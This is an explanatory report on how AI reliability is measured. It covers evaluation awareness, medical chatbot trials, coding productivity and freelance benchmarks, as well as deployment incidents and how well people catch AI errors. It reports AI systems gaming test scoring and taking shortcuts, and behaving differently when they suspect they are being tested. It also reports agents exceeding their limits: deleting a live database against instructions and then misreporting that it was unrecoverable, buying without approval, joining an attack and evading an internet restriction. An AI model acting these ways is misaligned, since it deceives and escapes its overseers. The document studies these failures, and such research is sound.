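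Cheating rates vary widely between models and tests. The security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, 2026). But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test. It can also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

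### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

To find out whether a model can recognise a test, researchers can ask it, read its reasoning, or examine its internal activity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had each model judge which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

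Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, reasoning that a model is unlikely to notice a test unprompted if it can't tell tests from real use when asked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A fixed set of questions also underestimated some models' scores by up to 0.08, and every model tended to rate records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of other models' work. The real records came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

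*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models with what the models wrote. It found a pattern of activity that differed between prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an evaluator. In every model, this pattern separated real chats from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. But real chats and benchmark questions also differ in format and subject, and earlier work cited in the paper found that models' apparent awareness largely tracked benchmark format.

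Anthropic uses internal readings in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These are the newest figures. The threshold requires the readings to link the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made, which is a stricter condition than suspecting a test. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) summarises an earlier measurement, in which Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The definitions differ, so 29% and 43% do not show a trend. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also indicates much higher awareness than before,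 according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi).

### Why a low rate of spoken awareness is ambiguous

The easiest way to check whether a model notices a test is to count how often its chain of thought mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used this method on tests of rule-bending and reports an extremely low rate. A low count could mean that the model did not notice the test. It could equally mean that the model noticed but did not write it down, or wrote it down in reasoning that the developer does not show to outsiders, as the researchers acknowledge. Li and colleagues point out that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

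The work of Heidari and colleagues supports this doubt, because their internal readings barely predicted which replies would mention a test. Their automatic judge, which they told to be cautious, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of replies. When the judge rescored the same replies on a scale from 0 to 100, the share with some sign of awareness rose from between 3% and 6% to between 57% and 67% for the fine-tuned Olmo models, and most of those scores were near the top of the scale. The measured rate of spoken awareness therefore depended mostly on the judge's instructions.

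A change in the rate between models is just as hard to interpret. If a new model mentions being tested less often than its predecessor did, it may be less suspicious or just less likely to voice its suspicions. OpenAI has warned that such reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

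Some evaluators have nonetheless treated a model's frequent mentions of being tested as a reason to distrust their results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of misconduct scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

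### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for reliability only if the model then acts differently. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the model's belief and keep the task the same. peralice took a coding task that tempted the model to take a shortcut and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but it suggests that the effect can appear from one version of a model to the next.

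Other experimenters have suppressed the internal activity associated with a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppression raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to a secondary summary by Longterm Wiki. The ordinary tests had therefore understated misaligned behaviour in both models.

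Many other studies have found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models noticeably changed how they complied with requests when they believed they were being observed. Heidari and colleagues cite a finding by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that putting thoughts about being tested into open-weight models' reasoning had little effect on their behaviour. But they also cite a study of Kimi K2.5 in which awareness made refusals more common. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes tests of ten mostly older or open models, whose rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the prompt said their answers might be monitored. These gaps are probably larger than those in an ordinary test, because telling a model that someone is watching is a much stronger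 cue than leaving it to notice.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

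The researchers' explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. When the models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The guess may not fully explain the gap, since the cases that mislead a model may also be harder, and the researchers say they matched tests to real cases only approximately. Wrong guesses seem to be common. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged what was being measured in about 70% of samples from one test by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

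A fixed adjustment can't correct for awareness, because its effect may depend on what the model thinks is being tested. A refund agent that suspects a test of honesty may follow the fare rules more strictly than usual, while one that suspects a test of kindness may give refunds it shouldn't. Anthropic's 43% figure has the same limitation. As cheema points out, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

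### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool, includes a filter that checks whether a scenario looks realistic, and Longterm Wiki reports that this reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3%. OpenAI has gone further by building tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe the method, in which testers remove the last reply and have a new model write it instead. Longterm Wiki reports that models recognised these tests far less often.

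Reusing real conversations as tests works best for a single reply. Suppose an airline replays yesterday's refund requests to a new agent. If the agent asks the passenger a question that the clerk never asked, or uses a tool that the clerk never used, the log contains no response and somebody has to invent one. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can notice inconsistencies in invented tool responses, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The parts of a conversation that are kept also carry traces of the model that wrote them. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed.

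Li and colleagues suggest that testers publish a score for how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results, so that readers know how much to trust a good safety score. cheema wants developers to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested, which would make awareness less important. Anthropic's written principles for Claude already include behaving consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An airline could check its refund agent for this consistency by running the same cases with and without a note saying that they are a test, and comparing the decisions. A small difference would be encouraging, but an agent that suspected a test in both conditions would also show no difference. The airline could then learn how the agent behaves only from refunds with real passengers.

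## What happens when models are put to work

The airline can learn from refunds with real passengers in three ways. It can run an experiment that randomly assigns passengers to the agent or a clerk, then compare how the two groups fare. If the difference is too large to be luck, the agent caused it. The airline can also use its records, for instance to compare complaints in the months before and after the agent started work. Records cover many more passengers, but a rise in complaints could also come from a stormy autumn. Finally, it can collect the cases that went badly wrong. If a passenger received two payments for one ticket, the airline knows that the agent can pay twice, but not how often it does.

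*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews studies in software engineering and medicine. It argues that organisations often commit substantial resources to agents based on expected gains, then find that the gains are marginal or, at worst, negative.

### A randomised trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten short scenarios to treat as if they had happened at home. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the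 right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, all released in 2024. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave every model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions, with no participant involved.

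| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

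People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, though that group also failed to name one more than half the time.

The table shows that about a quarter of the knowledge was lost on the way into the model. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations, and in 16 the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more of it later. In the notation used earlier, the researchers measured L(P) on scenarios written by doctors, while L(Q) depends on what a worried person thinks to type.

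More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' answers. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half of the people who saw one put it in their answer. Chatbots suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the chatbot's suggestions hardly better than at random. Two participants explained their choice partly by how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A badly calibrated model is especially dangerous to people who rely on how confident it seems.

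The models also made mistakes. One chatbot recommended calling part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Rabanser and colleagues measured the same sensitivity to wording on GAIA, where the stakes are much lower.

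The trial assigned participants to groups at random, so unlike most other studies of deployed models, it can support a causal claim that giving these people these chatbots did not improve their decisions. But the illnesses were invented and nobody in the study was in pain or frightened. Bean and colleagues wrote that later trials should move towards more realistic conditions. The models are also now two years old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. A newer model might ask the questions a doctor would ask, which would recover much of the information that users leave out. Persuading people to pick the right suggestion from a list may be harder, since that also depends on the people.

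### Code written and software shipped

Randomised trials of coding tools have had mixed results. In one from 2025, agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, review this evidence and then analyse existing records instead of running an experiment. They combined public data from GitHub, where many developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. The data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026.

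Measuring a tool's effect requires a comparison group. By 2026, a developer with no recorded AI use may well be using a chatbot in private, so Demirer and colleagues matched each person who adopted a tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The match had to be active on the same date and to have worked at a similar rate for the previous 12 weeks. People tend to install new software when they start a project, so without these requirements a burst of activity that had already begun would be attributed to the tool. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI as a check on the design, and found that users and their matches had followed the same trend before adoption.

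The gains were much larger for code than for finished software. With all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone), developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that people can install). Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

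Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. An invented example with equal weights shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and set both to 1 at the start. Output is then

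Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code from AI would raise output by only 26%, because people can review and release only so much of it.

Those gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though barely on one of them, SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

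These numbers are not failure rates, because the data do not show why a developer left a feature unreleased. The AI's code may have been faulty, or nobody may have wanted the feature. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and the marketplaces do not include software that companies write for their own use. The study does give fairly good evidence that success on a task is a poor guide to the success of the process that contains it. An agent that drafts refund decisions three times as fast will not triple the airline's refunds if a clerk still has to approve each one.

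### Paid projects and research questions

A work sample lies between a benchmark and real use. Researchers give a model a job that someone has done for pay or for publication, and ask qualified people to judge the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

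The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but that isn't a whole number of the 240 projects, whereas 15.8% is 38 of them. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the uncertainty range for Fable 5's score would be about 12% to 21%. The results do not include GPT-6 Astra, so the record may already be out of date.

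Part of the rise probably comes from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety, which develops the index with Scale AI, now runs each model in its own developer's coding harness, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget is spent. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A freelance client using a plain chatbot would see worse results.

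Even with all this help, a client would reject Fable 5's work on these projects about five times in six. The flaws are not always easy to spot. When asked for images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made by an image generator, but the 3D model the picture should have come from was a malformed block. Someone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

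That example also explains why the index still relies on people to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers adjusted its strictness until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human judges' combined acceptance rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, but it overestimated the newest models' acceptance rates by a factor of two to three. Because of this distribution shift, its errors on older models' work did not predict its errors on the newer models' better-looking work.

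The index's results are also a reason for caution about time horizons. METR's curve assumes that a model is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. On freelance projects, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. Current models can finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. An airline therefore could not assume that its agent is most reliable on the refunds its clerks process fastest.

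Freelance projects are more clearly specified than most jobs because they come with a brief and the necessary files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to accompany gains in real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not show that a model could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

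Research is a good test of how agents handle less neatly defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026; the team overlaps with the Princeton group that measured agents' consistency) obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. Because the answers were not online, the agent could not have seen them in training or looked them up. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

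Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed approaches much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small datasets that it had assembled by hand or generated. It spent less than half of its budget, although it could see how much was left, and finished with hours to spare. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never changed direction afterwards. It also broke explicit rules on paper length, which would have disqualified both submissions.

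A monitor could have seen these failures while the work was under way. The researchers had told the agent to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent responded by adding caveats to its findings, so its weakness was in acting on criticism.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors who graded them knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw almost all of the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is a less likely explanation. They also argue that the usual alternative, submitting AI-written papers to a conference for blind review, provides weaker evidence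 than it seems to. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted. An acceptance therefore shows that a system can produce an acceptable paper, but not how often it does.

### From test scores to failures in use

Developers want to know before release how often a model will fail with real users. Bean and colleagues checked two common ways of predicting this against their own trial. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected the 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who used that model. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons.

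The models' exam scores were higher than their users' success rates at choosing a course of action in 26 of the 30 cases, and at naming a condition in all 30. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score would not have reliably predicted users' success.

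Simulated patients hold a conversation, but in Bean and colleagues' study they still overestimated how well real users do. The study repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing a patient with no medical knowledge, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more often than real users, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, at least 13 points more often. Their results also varied less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either all succeeded or all failed.

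The simulation also did not reliably identify which scenarios would cause trouble. When the task was choosing a course of action with GPT-4o, a scenario that scored 30 points higher with simulated patients scored only about 10 points higher with people. For naming a condition, the relationship was roughly zero for all three models. Many benchmarks for agents also rely on simulated users, including τ-bench, which simulates passengers. Their scores may be too high for the same reason, although a customer making a booking has less to forget than a patient describing an illness.

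Mehta (2025) makes a much more encouraging claim in *Beyond Accuracy*. His framework scores agents on cost, speed, quality, safety and reliability, and he reports that the combined score "better predicts production success" than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.41. But none of his six agents went into production. The correlations are with the ratings of fifteen people who lead AI deployments, who each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated how ready the agent was on a five-point scale. The experts valued reliability most, and their ratings may be sensible, but those ratings are predictions that nobody has checked.

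The same paper is the source of a widely circulated statistic, a 37% gap between AI agents' performance in the laboratory and in real deployment. The AI Accelerator Institute repeats it as a research finding. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a company blog post, adds that the research behind it draws on production data from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Mehta did not measure the gap himself but cites a 2024 paper on teams of agents, which he credits to the wrong authors.

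*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues at AWS, 2024) tests whether a supervisor agent that hands out work to specialist agents does better than a single agent with all the tools. The team wrote 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. One language model played the customer, another made up the results of tool calls, and GPT-4o judged whether the agents had met a list of conditions. The results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were as follows.

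| Domain | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The figure of 37 is the difference, in percentage points, between success rates of 90% (27 of 30 simulated software projects) and 53% (16 of 30). Shu and colleagues describe it as the drop when one agent replaces the team. Mehta quotes both rates correctly, but in the same sentence reports the difference between them as a separate finding about laboratory and production. The paper by Shu and colleagues contains no production data, so the figure does not support that claim. It is also the largest of three differences in a small test of a 2024 model.

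The gap between how models perform in tests and in use may well be large, but no single number will describe it, and models can do better or worse in use. The medical chatbots did far worse with people than in tests, while OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real coding work than in its safety test. An operator has to measure the gap for its own task.

### Incidents

Some failures become public because they hurt or embarrass somebody. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Like the payment tool that blocks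 overpayments, this safeguard does not depend on the model.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had said Operator would ask for approval before a purchase. A year earlier, reporters at *The Markup* found that New York City's official chatbot for business owners was giving illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Any number of people could have received such answers before anyone noticed the mistake.

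In 2026, agents inside AI laboratories reached other organisations' systems. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been communicating during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The developers had meant to keep these agents in closed environments, so the incidents are evidence about containment as much as about the models.

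A single incident disproves a claim that something never happens. Operator's purchase of eggs without asking, for example, refuted any claim that it always asked before spending money. An incident can also reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought to test for.

What it cannot provide is a rate, because a rate also needs a count of the occasions on which the failure could have happened, and of the failures that nobody reported:

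failure rate = reported failures / (number of uses × share of failures reported)

Suppose the airline's agent has handled 365,000 refunds in a year and the airline has received one complaint about a double payment. If every double payment led to a complaint, the true rate would be between 1 in 14 million and 1 in 66,000, with 95% confidence. But passengers who receive too much money have little reason to complain. If only one in a hundred reports it, the upper end of that range becomes about 1 in 660. Passengers will probably report failures that cost them money much sooner, so complaints would overstate the share of the agent's errors that favor the airline.

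Counting agents instead of uses does not solve the problem, because the 1,200 agents were exchanging messages in the same evaluation and their decisions were not independent. The episode is closer to one observation than to 1,200, so the fact that 700 agents joined the attack does not mean there is a 58% chance that an agent of this sort will join one. Waymo can publish a crash rate because it records miles as well as crashes. Similarly, a company that runs a refund agent can count the refunds in its logs, and it can find unreported failures by having clerks recheck a random sample of the refunds that nobody complained about.

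## Whether people catch and correct a model's errors

Rechecking a sample of refunds works only if the clerks can recognise a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which also rely mainly on human evaluation.

Suppose the agent gets a share e of refunds wrong and the clerk catches a share d of those errors. If she fixes every error she catches and never spoils a correct refund, the share that still goes wrong is

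e(1 − d)

If 5% of a model's outputs contain errors, a clerk who catches 90% of them leaves 0.5% of the outputs wrong, and one who catches 16% leaves 4.2% wrong. In everyday work nobody knows what share of errors people catch, because nobody counts the ones they miss. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors or by using questions whose answers they already know.

### Doctors and chatbots

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, October 2026) reviews the evidence on whether doctors are good at catching a model's errors, as their long training and responsibility for the result would suggest. The most discouraging result it cites is from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which junior clinicians in simulated encounters spotted only 15.8% of the hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in medical information from GPT-4o. 13% of the clinicians spotted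 none, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. Ashoo warns against applying the 15.8% figure to experienced doctors.

He also cites a randomised trial, which *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes in more detail. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

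Only half the cases contained planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the bad advice lowered scores by about 29 points on the cases that had them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial does not show whether physicians would have done better with no chatbot, since the comparison group had one too. Every participant had the training, so the trial can show that it was not enough but cannot support Ashoo's conclusion that it made no difference.

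Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model made on its own in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers, and ran it on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

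The published counts also imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would therefore have been right more often by accepting every answer unread than by using their judgement, though they still did better with CORA than without it.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer in its cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Trusting the citations was sensible on average, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But it also makes readers vulnerable to wrong answers that come with plausible sources. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the support, so some may have seen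 it because CORA had already persuaded them.

Experience seems to protect people only partly against an AI's errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment from before the spread of language models in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers did so 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%.

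### Silent errors and visible ones

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would catch errors planted in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points and 29% when it was off by two.

At those two rates, most flags fall on correct refunds when errors are rare. If a clerk with the same rates checks 1,000 refunds and 50 are wrong, she flags 22 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. If the agent improves until only 10 are wrong, she flags about 4 wrong refunds and 99 right ones. Reversing every refund she flagged would do more harm than good, so each flagged refund has to be properly investigated. The experts in the study seldom acted on their doubts, and often disagreed with a planted error without changing their own rating of the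 video.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes people check a coding agent's work more closely. Thirty-six participants completed Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal, or visibly failed those checks. Every participant worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the results. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They missed these defects because they ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread that evidence when they had it.

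In earlier interviews, 12 regular AI users described how their attention lapsed. One checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The airline's clerks would probably behave similarly, noticing a payment that bounces but missing one that goes through to the wrong passenger.

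*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications from written requests, generated a login check with its logic inverted. The check blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. Nothing in the publishing process caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Better displays may not make people more accurate at catching a model's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people looked for errors in the record of an agent's steps. With the usual long log, they missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned display, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

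### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

On most software teams, a developer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it merges into the shared code. If it later causes trouble, someone can revert it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

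Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests authored per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, and the main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times. Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer roughly doubled, and review changed as a result.

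| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew so much, the number without review rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment.

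The merge and revert rates barely reflected any of this. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence about the quality of review, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces one. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the code is in use. The slight fall in reverts makes it unlikely that the company released a lot of bad code that its engineers soon noticed.

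But the revert rate has the same weakness as a count of complaints. It is roughly the share of changes that are defective multiplied by the chance that someone notices and undoes them. The rate is 2% whether 4% of changes are defective and engineers revert half of those, or 8% are defective and they revert a quarter. Engineers who read less of the code may well notice fewer defects. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can also go untouched for years.

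At the usage level of April 2026, AI was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, which gives some reason to suspect that quality fell. He and colleagues had no access to the company's records of reported bugs, so they cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, at least within two weeks. There is also a less worrying explanation for the flat revert rate. The old human reviews may rarely have caught serious faults, so thinner reviews did little harm. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

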